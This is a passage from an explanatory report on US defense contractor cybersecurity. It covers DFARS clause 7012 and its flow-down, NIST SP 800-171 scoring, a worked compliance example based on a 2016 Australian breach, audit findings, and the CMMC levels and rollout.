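The second step is to bind the companies that hold the information. The Department of Defense (2013) created clause 7012 in a rule that took effect on November 18, 2013. At first the clause covered only unclassified controlled technical information. The Department of Defense (2014) took the clause's minimum controls from NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security measures for the government's own systems.

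In August 2015 the Pentagon extended the clause to other kinds of protected information and replaced the list with NIST SP 800-171, a new standard for contractors. Many companies could not meet it immediately, and in December the Pentagon gave them until the end of 2017. The final version, issued in October 2016, tied the definition of covered information to the National Archives registry, set a requirement for cloud providers and exempted purchases of off-the-shelf goods.

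The deadline of December 31, 2017, is still in the text. Companies with CUI have therefore had a contractual duty to meet the standard since well before CMMC, which added ways to verify compliance. The Pentagon began adding these verification requirements to contracts with an interim rule in September 2020 (Department of Defense, 2025).

### What the clause requires

Paragraph (a) defines the terms, and paragraph (b) requires "adequate security" on every covered system. For a company's own systems, the minimum is NIST SP 800-171, in whichever version is in effect when the government invites bids. Under that text, new contracts would have moved to Revision 3 after its publication in May 2024, but the Pentagon kept the standard at Revision 2 by issuing a class deviation, an order to contracting officers to depart from the published rules. *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information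 and Cyber Incident Reporting*, from the industry group ND-ISAC, summarizes the change.

A contractor that considers a requirement irrelevant, or has an equally effective alternative, can ask the contracting officer in writing for permission to depart from it, and the Pentagon's chief information officer decides. Separate requirements apply to systems that a company runs on the government's behalf.

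Paragraph (b) also requires a contractor that keeps covered information with an outside cloud provider to ensure that the provider meets requirements equivalent to the Moderate level of FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. The provider must comply with the clause's terms on reporting and investigating breaches as well. A machine shop that stores drawings in a consumer file-sharing account is therefore likely to be violating its contract even if nobody steals them. FedRAMP is changing its levels in 2026, and contractors told the coalition they worried that the Pentagon might not accept the new Class C certification as equivalent to Moderate.

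Paragraphs (c) to (g) set out what a contractor must do after a cyber incident, beginning with a report to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Paragraphs (h) to (j) govern what the government may do with the information it receives from the contractor. Under (k) and (l), the contractor must obey the laws on monitoring communications and remains bound by any other security duties.

Paragraph (m), the flow-down provision, requires the contractor to include the entire clause, including paragraph (m) itself, in any subcontract whose performance will involve covered defense information or that provides transport and logistics support the government has designated as critical to military operations. The contractor may change only the names of the parties. It must also decide whether the information a subcontractor needs is still covered defense information, and consult the contracting officer if necessary.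 Morgan Lewis' *CMMC in Effect* (2026) explains that CMMC requirements likewise apply only to subcontractors that handle federal contract information or CUI.

Subcontractors send requests to vary from the standard directly to the contracting officer, and breach reports directly to the Pentagon, which assigns each report a number. The subcontractor tells its customer about the request and passes on the report number, which each customer then passes up the chain to the prime. This gives the Pentagon some contact with companies it has no contract with, but the subcontractor has to initiate it.

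Contracting officers leave the clause out of contracts that are solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items, which are goods sold in quantity to the public and supplied to the government unchanged. A commercial product modified for the military does not qualify, and paragraph (m) expressly includes subcontracts that involve covered information, even when they are for commercial products. The supplier of catalog resin for the aircraft panel has no duty under the clause because it receives no protected information. If the molding company sent it a controlled specification and asked for a special resin, the clause would apply.

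### The clauses in force after the 2026 rewrite

In 2025, the government began rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide contracting rulebook that DFARS supplements. The changes to the security sections took effect for Pentagon contracts on February 1, 2026, through another class deviation, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). It remains in force until the Pentagon rescinds it or incorporates it into the rules.

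Most of the change is renumbering. The instructions on safeguarding moved from DFARS subpart 204.73 to section 240.370, and those on CMMC from subpart 204.75 to section 240.371, according to the law firm blog MSLaw. Redstone GCI's *SPRS Self Assessment Requirements Remain for CMMC Despite DFARS Overhaul Changes* identifies two renumbered clauses. One notice to bidders was removed, and Summit 7's *The End of SPRS Scores Sort Of* explains that it had come to duplicate the CMMC self-assessment.

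| Subject | Current number | Earlier number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safeguards for federal contract information | FAR 52.240-93 | FAR 52.204-21 | In force |
| Notice to bidders about safeguarding | DFARS 252.204-7008 | Same | In force |
| Limits on using other companies' breach reports | DFARS 252.204-7009 | Same | In force for firms that help the government handle such reports |
| Safeguarding, breach reports and flow-down | DFARS 252.204-7012 | Same | In force |
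| Notice to bidders about assessments | None | DFARS 252.204-7019 | Removed |
| Assessments against NIST SP 800-171 | DFARS 252.240-7997 | DFARS 252.204-7020 | In force, without the basic self-assessment |
| Required CMMC level | DFARS 252.204-7021 | Same | In force, but with outside audits suspended |
| Notice to bidders of the CMMC level | DFARS 252.204-7025 | Same | In force wherever 7021 applies |

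The Pentagon has revised the deviation three times. In the July 2026 revision, it told contracting officers to work with program offices to remove or revise CMMC requirements in new and existing contracts. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* described the September 3 revision as making the suspension binding, but the July text already contained that instruction to contracting officers. The September revision left the CMMC section unchanged, according to Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028*. Until November 9, 2028, clause 7021 goes into a contract only if the program office decides that a particular CMMC level is necessary. After that date, the clause is due to apply whenever the contractor's systems will handle federal contract information or CUI.

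The Department of Defense text in the published code still lists 7019 and 7020, so anyone who looks up the rules there will find an outdated list. Older contracts may also contain the old numbers until the parties modify them.

### One drawing, three handovers

The panel drawing shows how the two steps work together. The molding company is the second tier, counting the prime as the first, and the machine shop is the third. Suppose the shop orders a drilling fixture, a frame that holds the panel in position, from a small fourth-tier firm.

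The prime's engineers made the drawing, so they have to recognize it as CUI and mark it. Before sending it to the molding company, the prime must put clause 7012 into the subcontract. That clause does not give the prime a right to inspect the molding company, but the prime can ask for proof of security and negotiate a right to inspect. Government assessors can inspect the company under clause 252.240-7997, but their time is limited and they may choose not to.

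The most likely failure at this handover is that the prime sends too much. Its engineers may keep the panel drawing in a package with drawings of the surrounding structure, and sending the whole package is easier than separating out one drawing. The molding company then has to protect files it never needed, and a thief who breaks in gets more. Primes can stop this unnecessary sharing without inspecting anyone. Snodgrass (2026), in *CMMC Update*, a newsletter for contractors, urged the Pentagon to press them to do so, which she said would instantly reduce the number of companies that have to meet the standard.

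At the second handover, the molding company copies the hole positions into a new file for the shop's drilling machine. The new file is still covered, but the molding company must recognize that and put the clause into the shop's subcontract. A file of coordinates may have nowhere to print a marking. If the molding company doesn't state the file's status in the order or the covering email, the shop receives an unlabeled list of numbers that it has a duty to protect, with no obvious way to know about that duty. The prime may not know which shop got the work, so only the molding company is in a position to check on the shop, and it may have no security staff.

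At the third handover, the shop attaches the same file to its standard purchase order, which does not include clause 7012. This breaks the shop's contract with the molding company, but the fixture maker has broken no contract because it never agreed to meet NIST SP 800-171 or to report a break-in. Export-control law still restricts whom the fixture maker may give the data to, but does not impose the standard's 110 requirements. If hackers copy the file from the fixture maker's computer, the Pentagon may never hear of it.

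Small failure rates compound along such a chain. If nine out of ten handovers passed on both the clause and the marking, and failures were independent, a fourth-tier firm would receive both about 73 percent of the time, and a sixth-tier firm about 59 percent. Nobody has published the real rates, which surely vary with the customer and the type of file.

The machine shop could have avoided the third handover by making the fixture itself. It could also have sent the coordinates without the part's name or purpose. The contracting officer would have to decide whether the bare coordinates were still CUI, and a third-tier shop may not know how to reach that officer.

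## The security controls and how a contractor is scored

A contractor that signs clause 7012 agrees to meet NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *SP 800-171 Revision 2* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2020) sets out 110 requirements in 14 families. Revision 2 is still the version that applies. While CMMC is under review, the Pentagon is enforcing it through self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC* (2026).

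### The 110 requirements

Most of the requirements describe a result and leave the method to the company. The table gives one example from each family. Its last column shows how many points a company would lose if it met none of that family's requirements, under the scoring method explained below.

| Family | Requirements | Example | Most points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 22 | Limit users to the functions they need | 54 |
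| Awareness and training | 3 | Teach staff the security risks of their work | 11 |
| Audit and accountability | 9 | Keep logs that trace each action to one person | 19 |
| Configuration management | 9 | Turn off programs and services nobody needs | 33 |
| Identification and authentication | 11 | Use multi-factor login | 27 |
| Incident response | 3 | Be able to detect, contain and recover from a break-in | 11 |
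| Maintenance | 6 | Supervise repair technicians who lack authorization | 18 |
| Media protection | 9 | Wipe drives before disposal | 23 |
| Personnel security | 2 | Screen people before giving them access to CUI | 8 |
| Physical protection | 6 | Escort visitors | 14 |
| Risk assessment | 3 | Scan for known software flaws | 9 |
| Security assessment | 4 | Check whether the controls are effective | 13 |
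| System and communications protection | 16 | Separate public-facing servers from the internal network | 42 |
| System and information integrity | 7 | Correct software flaws promptly | 31 |
| Total | 110 | | 313 |

The machine shop from the earlier example keeps the panel's hole positions in a folder on its file server. Under access control, the machinists can open that folder but the bookkeeper can't, and the server's administrator reads email from an ordinary account. If the bookkeeper opens a malicious attachment, the intruder gets only the bookkeeper's access.

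Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a small hardware key. The shop needs it for every administrator login and for anyone else who logs in over a network. Several requirements concern patching, which means installing fixes for known software flaws. The shop has to scan for flaws, follow security alerts and correct problems "in a timely manner", but Revision 2 doesn't specify a number of days.

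The shop also has to record who did what on its systems, protect the records from deletion and synchronize its computers' clocks so that entries from different machines can be matched by time. Someone has to read the records together, since a login at 3 a.m. and a large download an hour later may each look harmless alone. For incident response, the shop needs a working process for containing and reporting a break-in, and it has to test it.

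### What Revision 3 changes

Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171 is Ross and Pillitteri's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (2024). The security company ISI Defense counts 97 requirements in 17 families in its guide, *NIST 800-171 Rev 3*. The new families cover planning, the purchase of systems and services, and supply chain risk. Having fewer requirements than Revision 2 doesn't necessarily mean less work, because NIST merged some requirements into longer ones with several parts, according to the law firm Wiley's *NIST Publishes SP 800-171 Revision 3*.

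Revision 3 is also more specific. Revision 2 requires a company to update its security plan "periodically", which could mean every month or every five years. NIST removed that word and added dozens of blanks where an agency can specify a value, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Final Version of NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3*. Companies had worried that agencies would fill in the blanks with conflicting requirements.

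Contractors may adopt Revision 3 early if they still meet Revision 2, according to the Department of Defense's briefing slides, *CMMC Alignment to NIST Standards* (2025). The Pentagon plans to adopt the new version through a formal rule and to write a new scoring method for it. It will need one because the current point values depend partly on a distinction between "basic" and "derived" requirements that NIST dropped, as GovWin IQ's *NIST Finalizes Guidelines for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* notes. Revision 3 also merged requirements, so if the new method gives no partial credit, a company that misses one part of a long requirement will lose all the points for it.

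### Extra requirements against state attackers

NIST wrote a supplement, SP 800-172, for CUI that belongs to a critical program or an especially valuable system. NIST intends it to defend against advanced persistent threats, such as the groups that broke into the airlines and shipping companies. Agencies choose which of its requirements to impose.

For CMMC Level 3, the Pentagon chose 24 requirements from the 2021 edition. They include:

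- a security operations center that works around the clock, though some staff may be on call
- searches for intruders who have evaded the existing controls
- penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, at least once a year
- isolation of sensitive systems from the rest of the network
- a plan for managing risks from suppliers

Several of these help only once an intruder has got in, which is reasonable to assume of a patient, well-funded attacker. NIST published a new edition, Pillitteri and Ross's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026), in May 2026, but the CMMC scoring rule still cited the 2021 edition in June. The difference affects few contractors yet because, according to McGuireWoods (2026), the July suspension also stopped the phase that would have introduced Level 3 assessments.

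### How the score works

The Pentagon's scoring method dates from 2020. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces it in full, and the eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* (2026), the current regulation, has the same point values. A company starts with 110 points, one for each requirement, and subtracts points for each requirement it doesn't meet:

- five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI
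- three points if the effect is specific and confined
- one point if the effect is limited or indirect

The score is 110 − 5*a* − 3*b* − *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of unmet requirements worth five, three and one points. Up to 44 requirements can be worth five points, 14 are worth three and 51 are worth one. A company that met none of them would lose 220 + 42 + 51 = 313 points and score −203. The remaining requirement is a system security plan, a document that describes the company's systems and how it meets each requirement. It has no point value because an assessor can't score a company without one.

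Only two requirements allow partial credit, multi-factor login and encryption. A company that has introduced multi-factor login for 75 percent of its users has generally not met the requirement and loses five points, but it loses only three if the login covers all remote users and administrators. A company that encrypts CUI with a product the government hasn't validated loses three points, and one that doesn't encrypt it loses five. A written plan to fix a gap earns no points, but a company that has gaps and no such plan loses three more.

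Other rules are more lenient. If old manufacturing equipment can't meet a requirement, the company can describe the exception in its security plan and count the requirement as met. The same applies to a temporary problem that the company is fixing, such as an update that invalidates its encryption product's approval. A company can therefore get a perfect score even if some of its machines don't meet every requirement.

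The Pentagon explained its weights with examples but published no data to support them, and some look odd. A company loses one point for not controlling where CUI flows, the same as for not displaying privacy and security notices. Yet unnecessary sharing of files was one of the most likely failures in the panel example.

The minimum passing score for Level 2 is 88, and according to the Pentagon's slides, a company must also fully meet the critical requirements. A company needs all 110 points at Level 2 before it can start Level 3, which has a separate score with one point for each of its 24 requirements.

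### A worked example

The example company is invented. It makes aircraft brackets and has 50 employees and one IT person. Most of its failings are based on accounts of the 2016 Australian breach in iTnews' *Hacked Aussie defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans* and ZEUS News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack* (2017). Neither account describes the victim's login system, log reviews or incident plan in detail, but the intruder read staff email with stolen passwords and went unnoticed for months, so the example company is also weak in all three areas.

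| Failing | Requirement | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk software has a year-old flaw | 3.14.1, correct flaws promptly | 5 |
| Nobody scans for known flaws | 3.11.2, scan for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Nobody decides which flaws to fix first | 3.11.3, fix vulnerabilities according to risk | 1 |
| Helpdesk server shares a network with engineering files | 3.13.5, separate public-facing systems | 5 |
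| Unneeded services face the internet | 3.4.7, restrict nonessential services | 5 |
| Factory settings remain in place | 3.4.2, enforce secure settings | 5 |
| Anyone can log in as "guest" with the password "guest" | 3.5.2, verify users' identities | 5 |
| All machines have the same administrator login | 3.3.2, trace actions to individuals | 3 |
| Helpdesk software has full administrator rights | 3.1.5, give the least privilege needed | 3 |
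| Staff log in with only a password | 3.5.3, use multi-factor login | 5 |
| Powerful accounts have simple passwords | 3.5.7, require complex passwords | 1 |
| Nobody reads the logs together | 3.3.5, correlate log reviews | 5 |
| Nobody watches network traffic | 3.14.6, monitor for attacks | 5 |
| Strange logins go unnoticed | 3.14.7, identify unauthorized use | 3 |
| There is no process for handling a break-in | 3.6.1, establish incident handling | 5 |
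| Total | 15 unmet requirements | 61 |

The company scores 110 − 61 = 49. It meets 95 of the 110 requirements, or 86 percent, but is 39 points short of passing. Another assessor might reach a slightly different score. For example, the shared administrator login arguably also violates 3.5.1, which requires the company to identify its users, and that would reduce the score to 44.

Multi-factor login for administrators and remote users would raise the company's score from 49 to 51, and extending it to everyone would raise the score to 54. Twelve more five-point failures, such as untrained staff, no inventory of computers and no control over USB drives, would instead lower the score from 49 to −11. Even with that negative score, the company would still meet 83 requirements.

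The score adds up gaps, but an intruder may need only one of them to get in. If the company fixed everything except the helpdesk flaw, it would score 105, and an intruder could still break into the helpdesk server. The other controls would still limit the damage, because the server would no longer share a network with the engineering files or have full administrator rights. A high score is probably a better guide to how far an intruder could go than to whether one could get in.

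### The whole company or a separate environment

The bracket maker could raise its score by fixing its whole network. It could also build an enclave, a separate environment for CUI, and leave most other systems outside the assessment. Systems that protect the enclave, such as a firewall or log server, remain in scope even if they never hold CUI.

Suppose 12 of the 50 employees work with controlled drawings. With an enclave, the company has to secure those 12 people's accounts and computers, and the servers they use. The other 38 keep their ordinary email and laptops. If the whole company is in scope, all 50 need multi-factor login, training and monitored computers, but nobody has to remember which system a file belongs on.

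Enclaves are more practical for office work than for manufacturing. A drilling machine, for example, needs a file of hole positions, so the company must either include the machine in the enclave or have somebody carry the file to it on a USB drive, which the company also has to control. Employees may move files out of the enclave because the ordinary system is more convenient.

Universities would find it hard to bring an entire campus up to the standard because students and visitors constantly connect their own devices. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked the Pentagon for more flexible requirements and better access to its compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

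The enclave also has to be well separated from the rest of the network. In the Australian breach, the intruder went from the helpdesk server to the computer that controls logins for the whole network, and eventually took files from the company's document store. A well-separated enclave would probably have protected those files even if the intruder had taken over every other computer, but one whose administrators used the same passwords as everyone else would have helped little.

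An enclave keeps a company's sensitive files in one place, which makes them easier to protect but increases the loss if that protection fails. A separate enclave for each weapons program would limit that loss but require more administration.

The Pentagon scores each system security plan separately, so a company can report 110 for an enclave used by 12 people while the rest of its network is badly secured. This is legitimate if no CUI leaves the enclave. A customer who sees the score still needs to ask which systems it covers.

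### Cloud and managed service providers

A company with one IT person can't easily patch every machine, read the logs and answer alarms at night. NIST published a handbook to help manufacturers meet the standard (NIST, 2017), but companies still need staff to do the work. Many small companies therefore rent an enclave from a cloud provider or hire a managed service provider, an outside firm that runs its customers' computers remotely.

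The provider can take over much of the technical work, including patches, backups and monitoring. The contractor still has to decide who needs a drawing, tell the provider when an employee leaves and keep the drawing out of ordinary email. It also remains responsible to its customer for the 110 requirements. The two companies therefore need a written list of who does what, or each may assume that the other is reading the logs.

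Intruders can also enter a company's network through its managed service provider. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC, 2017) described a break-in at a construction services company in which the intruder used the provider's account on the company's network to install malicious software. ACSC warned that an intruder who compromises one provider may reach the data of many customers.

ACSC rated the risk low when the provider's staff work inside the customer's network and the provider has no outside connection to it. The risk was high when the provider connects through a single machine, typically one open to the internet, and extreme when it has unrestricted access from its own network. A small contractor usually hires a provider to avoid having staff on site, so it may not be able to afford the low-risk arrangement. It can still limit the provider's account to particular machines, require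 multi-factor login and log the account's activity.

### Whether the controls work

The requirements address the weaknesses in the Australian breach. A timely patch would have fixed the helpdesk flaw, and changing the default passwords would have closed another possible way in. Separate networks and limited administrator rights would have confined the intruder, and monitoring might have shortened the intrusion, which lasted several months. These are ordinary measures, but one IT person would struggle to maintain them all.

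The controls are less effective against an intruder with valid credentials, because the intruder's activity looks like an employee's. Multi-factor login helps, but Revision 2 doesn't specify which kind. In *Brilliant at the Basics*, a July 2026 list of ten practices, the Department of War puts phishing-resistant login first and urges companies to move away from text-message codes and push notifications. A company that still uses those methods can apparently earn full marks.

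The Australian intruder also stole password hashes (the scrambled versions of passwords that Windows computers store) and apparently used some of them directly, without working out the passwords. Extra checks at the login screen don't necessarily stop that, so limits on what each account can do and staff who notice odd behavior become more important.

No company can patch a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. ACSC reported that attackers had quickly adapted leaked tools for such flaws and had bypassed some of the patches that followed. Separate networks and good logs can limit the damage, but they don't stop attackers from getting in through the flaw.

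Installing updates promptly can do harm if attackers have tampered with them. In 2017, attackers altered an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian company's software, and customers who installed it received the destructive program NotPetya. NotPetya then spread between computers through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already published a fix, so patching Windows would still have slowed the spread. Revision 3's supply chain family addresses this kind of risk more directly than Revision 2 does, but a machine shop has little power to inspect a software company.

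The controls don't solve the aggregation problem either, since a company could meet all 110 requirements and still build up the same collection as the Navy contractor.

The strongest claim that basic controls work comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which stated that eight measures recommended by the Australian Signals Directorate would have prevented or limited every compromise the directorate had investigated in several years. The eight measures overlap with the NIST requirements, for example on patching and administrator rights, but the list is different and much shorter. The agency that wrote the list also made this judgment after the fact, and "limited" could cover anything from a small loss to a large one. The claim doesn't show how often companies with the controls were breached anyway.

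In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued for keeping the standard strict. But the Pentagon's scoring documents contain no evidence that contractors with higher scores lose less data. The regulation describes the score more modestly, as a measure of "implementation status". There appears to be no public comparison of breach rates between high-scoring and low-scoring contractors.

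The known breaches show the damage weak security can do, but they also leave open how well a fully compliant company would have done against the same attackers. The Australian breach happened before the Pentagon's 2017 deadline for meeting the standard, and the officials who described the Navy theft didn't explain how the hackers got in.

The Pentagon could investigate whether contractors with higher scores suffer fewer breaches, because it receives both the scores and the contractors' breach reports. But simply comparing the two would be misleading. Companies with valuable files attract more attacks and may also spend more on security, and the most watchful companies may report the most break-ins, as perhaps happened in the Senate inquiry. The Pentagon would learn more by counting breaches that outsiders discovered, or by hiring testers to attack a random sample of willing companies and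 seeing whether those with higher scores held out longer.

Any such study would also have to account for the age of the scores. A company assesses itself for Level 2 every three years and affirms each year that it still complies. It could patch everything for its assessment and be as exposed as the Australian firm a year later, with the same score on file. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in September 2026 that CMMC should depend less on assessments at a single point in time.

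## Checking that contractors comply

A score is reliable only if whoever calculated it was competent and honest. For years, contractors calculated their own scores or reported none. Government assessors who inspected contractors found that most did not fully meet the standard. With CMMC, the Pentagon tried to have outsiders check companies that hold weapons data.

### Four ways to check a contractor

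The simplest check is to accept the company's own statement that it complies. A company that bids on a contract containing clause 7012 attests that it meets NIST SP 800-171 or will do so, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). The government spends almost no staff time on this and learns nothing about the company's network. Most contractors faced no other check until late 2020.

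The second method is a recorded self-score, which the company calculates and sends as a total to the Pentagon's supplier database. The original clause, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), required a summary score, the version of the standard and the name of whoever did the assessment. An official could therefore see that a company had 95 points, but not which requirements it had missed. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) rated confidence in such a score as "Low" because the company generated it itself.

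In the third method, the contractor hires a private assessor, known in CMMC as a C3PAO. The assessor reads documents, interviews employees and tests some of the controls. This requires fewer government staff, but the Pentagon has to trust a firm that the contractor chose and paid.

Government assessors from DIBCAC, the Pentagon's assessment center, provide the fourth. They review a company's documents in a "medium" assessment and also have the company demonstrate its controls in a "high" one. John Ellis, an official at the center's parent agency, said in 2022 that the center had assessed about 300 companies since 2019, according to Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*. About 20,000 companies had scores in the database at the time, so assessing them all at that rate would have taken roughly 200 years. The center was growing from about 50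 employees to 150, which might have cut that to about 70 years.

| Check | What the checker examines | Who does the work | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's statement | Nothing | Nobody | Anything the company overlooks or hides |
| Recorded self-score | The company's own plan and systems | Company staff | Requirements the company misunderstands or overstates |
| Private assessor | Documents, interviews and selected tests | Certified assessors paid by the company | Systems outside the agreed boundary, later changes |
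| Government assessor | Documents, sometimes with demonstrations | Government specialists | The same, and most companies, since assessors are few |

All four check for security controls, and none is designed to find an intruder already in the network, although the best-supported pattern in the known thefts was that they were discovered late.

### What inspectors found

In June 2018 the secretary of defense asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out whether contractors were protecting CUI. For the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, involved no CUI, or kept the CUI on government networks. They examined the other nine and one company from an earlier audit,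 and reported on the security controls of nine of those ten:

- At least seven did not consistently use multi-factor login.
- Seven allowed weak passwords.
- Six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities.
- Six did not protect CUI on USB drives and other removable media.
- Eight had lax limits on idle sessions or failed logins.
- Three did not produce and review reports of activity on their systems.

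All nine contractors had clause 7012 in their contracts. At one, which used only passwords, the system administrator said multi-factor login was a financial hardship for small businesses and believed it wasn't standard for them. Another company thought multi-factor login was unnecessary because its building was well protected. These explanations sound more like misjudgment than fraud, but the same people would probably repeat the mistake in a self-assessment.

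The sample was small and not random, so it can't show what share of all contractors had these problems. Some of the findings were debatable. The inspector general wanted passwords of at least 15 characters and a lock after 15 minutes of inactivity, but NIST SP 800-171 sets neither number. The Pentagon's deputy chief information officer refused to require them, arguing that the government-wide CUI rules prohibited stricter requirements. That dispute doesn't affect the findings on multi-factor login or unfixed vulnerabilities.

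The 2019 audit was one of five that the inspector general published on the subject between 2018 and 2023.

| Published | Subject | Contractors examined | Recommendations on security weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Missile Defense Agency contractors | 7 | 3 |
| July 2019 | CUI on contractors' networks | 10 | 80 |
| June 2020 | Artificial intelligence data and technology | 2 | 14 |
| February 2022 | Academic and research contractors | 10 | 18 |
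| June 2023 | The Pentagon's CUI program | 3 | 1 |

The five audits covered 29 companies and institutions, three of which appeared in more than one audit. In four of the audits, the inspector general found poor login security, unprotected removable media, and vulnerabilities that contractors had failed to find or fix in time. All ten research contractors violated the NIST standard, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

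The contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance and were slow to create one. In October 2023, 24 recommendations about their oversight were still open, some after four years. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* pointed out that the 2020 rule requiring recorded scores did not apply to existing contracts unless the parties extended them.

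DIBCAC inspected far more companies. Ellis said that only about 25 percent of the 300 met all 110 requirements, and that the self-reported data showed the opposite, with many very high scores. One company first scored around −200, close to the lowest possible score, and later improved to a positive two-digit score.

The gap is striking, but the two sets of numbers don't measure quite the same thing. A company that misses a single one-point requirement has 109 points and still counts among the 75 percent that failed. The 300 also weren't a random sample, since the center began with some of the Pentagon's "largest contractors", according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*. Small companies may well have done worse because they can't afford such big security teams, although large companies have more systems that can fail.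 Comparing each company's self-score with the government's score would give stronger evidence, but Ellis didn't provide that comparison. In at least one case, a company settled a federal fraud claim after DIBCAC found its self-score drastically overstated, according to Summit 7's *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement*.

The same failings have persisted. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, a slide presentation by Henderson and Spence (2022), lists government-validated encryption and multi-factor login as the most commonly unmet requirements. In May 2026, the center's director told Federal News Network that the same two were the hardest (*DIBCAC's Nick DelRosso on evolving role of CMMC assessments*, 2026). He explained that a company may have to replace products that don't support validated encryption. If its products do support it, the company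 still has to turn on a special mode and test whether anything else breaks.

Contractors have doubts about their own scores too. In a survey by CyberSheath, only two-thirds of those that submitted self-assessments in 2026 were very or extremely confident that their scores were accurate, Cybersecurity Dive reported. CyberSheath is a consulting firm that helps companies comply, so it benefits from such doubts.

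Self-assessment also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Kelly Fletcher, then the Pentagon's principal deputy chief information officer, said in 2022 that companies that complied were competing against others that didn't. A company that skips the expensive controls can offer a lower price, and its reported score may look just as good if nobody checks it.

### From five levels to three

The Pentagon began developing CMMC in 2019. That December, Congress passed a law giving the Pentagon until February 1, 2020, to create a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity. The first version of CMMC had five levels. It added its own practices to the NIST requirements and called for an outside assessment at every level, even for companies that held only federal contract information.

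Companies objected to the first version's complexity, number of requirements and especially assessment costs, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). In November 2021 the Pentagon announced a second version with three levels. It dropped the extra practices and let some companies assess themselves.

This version needed two regulations. The program rule, 32 CFR Part 170, defines the levels and specifies who may assess whom. The Pentagon published it in October 2024, and it took effect on December 16. The contract rule, which took effect on November 10, 2025, allowed contracting officers to require a CMMC level in contracts. According to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), officers who do so can't award a contract, exercise an option or extend the work unless the company has a current passing result. Previously,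 companies could win contracts by promising to comply.

### What each level requires

Level 2 has two forms, which share the same 110 requirements and differ in who checks them.

| | Level 1 | Level 2, self-assessed | Level 2, certified | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Federal contract information | CUI outside the defense categories | CUI in the defense categories | CUI that needs extra protection |
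| Requirements | 15 | 110 | 110 | 110 plus 24 |
| Assessor | The company | The company | C3PAO | C3PAO, then DIBCAC |
| Valid for | 1 year | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Affirmation of compliance | Every year | Every year | Every year | Every year |
| May finish within 180 days | Nothing | Some minor requirements | Some minor requirements | Some of the 24 |
| Status since July 2026 | In force | In force | Suspended | Suspended |

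Controlled technical information is one of four defense categories in the National Archives registry, so a company holding the stealth panel drawing from the earlier example would have needed a certificate.

A company that narrowly misses full compliance at Level 2 can get a conditional status if it scores at least 88 points and has a written plan to close the remaining gaps within 180 days. The program rule allows only one-point requirements in that plan, with an exception for encryption that the government hasn't validated. The rule also excludes a few one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors. If the company misses the deadline, the conditional status expires.

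This restriction corrects a weakness in the score. The invented bracket maker in the previous section could reach 105 points without fixing its helpdesk software, but it would get no status because that gap is worth five points. Another company with 88 points and 22 minor gaps could get conditional status.

### The planned phases and the rule for subcontractors

The Pentagon planned to introduce the requirements over three years, so that companies could prepare and the number of assessors could grow.

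| Phase | Planned start | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Level 2 certificates from private assessors |
| 3 | November 10, 2027 | Level 3 assessments by the government |
| 4 | November 10, 2028 | CMMC in all contracts it covers, including option periods |

The Pentagon could require certificates ahead of schedule for sensitive work or, in the second and third phases, postpone them until it extended a contract, as the lawyer Cullinan (2026) noted. According to CSIS, some program offices were already asking for certificates in 2026, before Phase 2. The July suspension stopped the rollout during Phase 1.

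Under section 170.23 of the program rule, the level a subcontractor needs depends on the information it will handle. A subcontractor that receives only federal contract information needs Level 1, while one that receives CUI needs at least a Level 2 self-assessment. If the prime's contract requires a Level 2 certificate, any subcontractor with CUI from that contract needs one too.

A subcontractor's minimum is still Level 2 when the prime needs Level 3. If the stealth aircraft is sensitive enough for the Pentagon to require Level 3 of the prime, the prime must meet the 24 extra requirements, but the molding company can hold the same panel drawing with only a Level 2 certificate. The prime or the Pentagon may demand more, but the rule doesn't require them to. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own argument that information keeps its value as it moves down the supply chain.

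Primes often require more than the work calls for. CSIS found that they increasingly imposed Level 2 on small subcontractors whose current work involved no CUI, in case the primes had to share some later. This protects the prime against a mistake, but the subcontractor pays for the extra compliance.

### One Level 2 assessment, step by step

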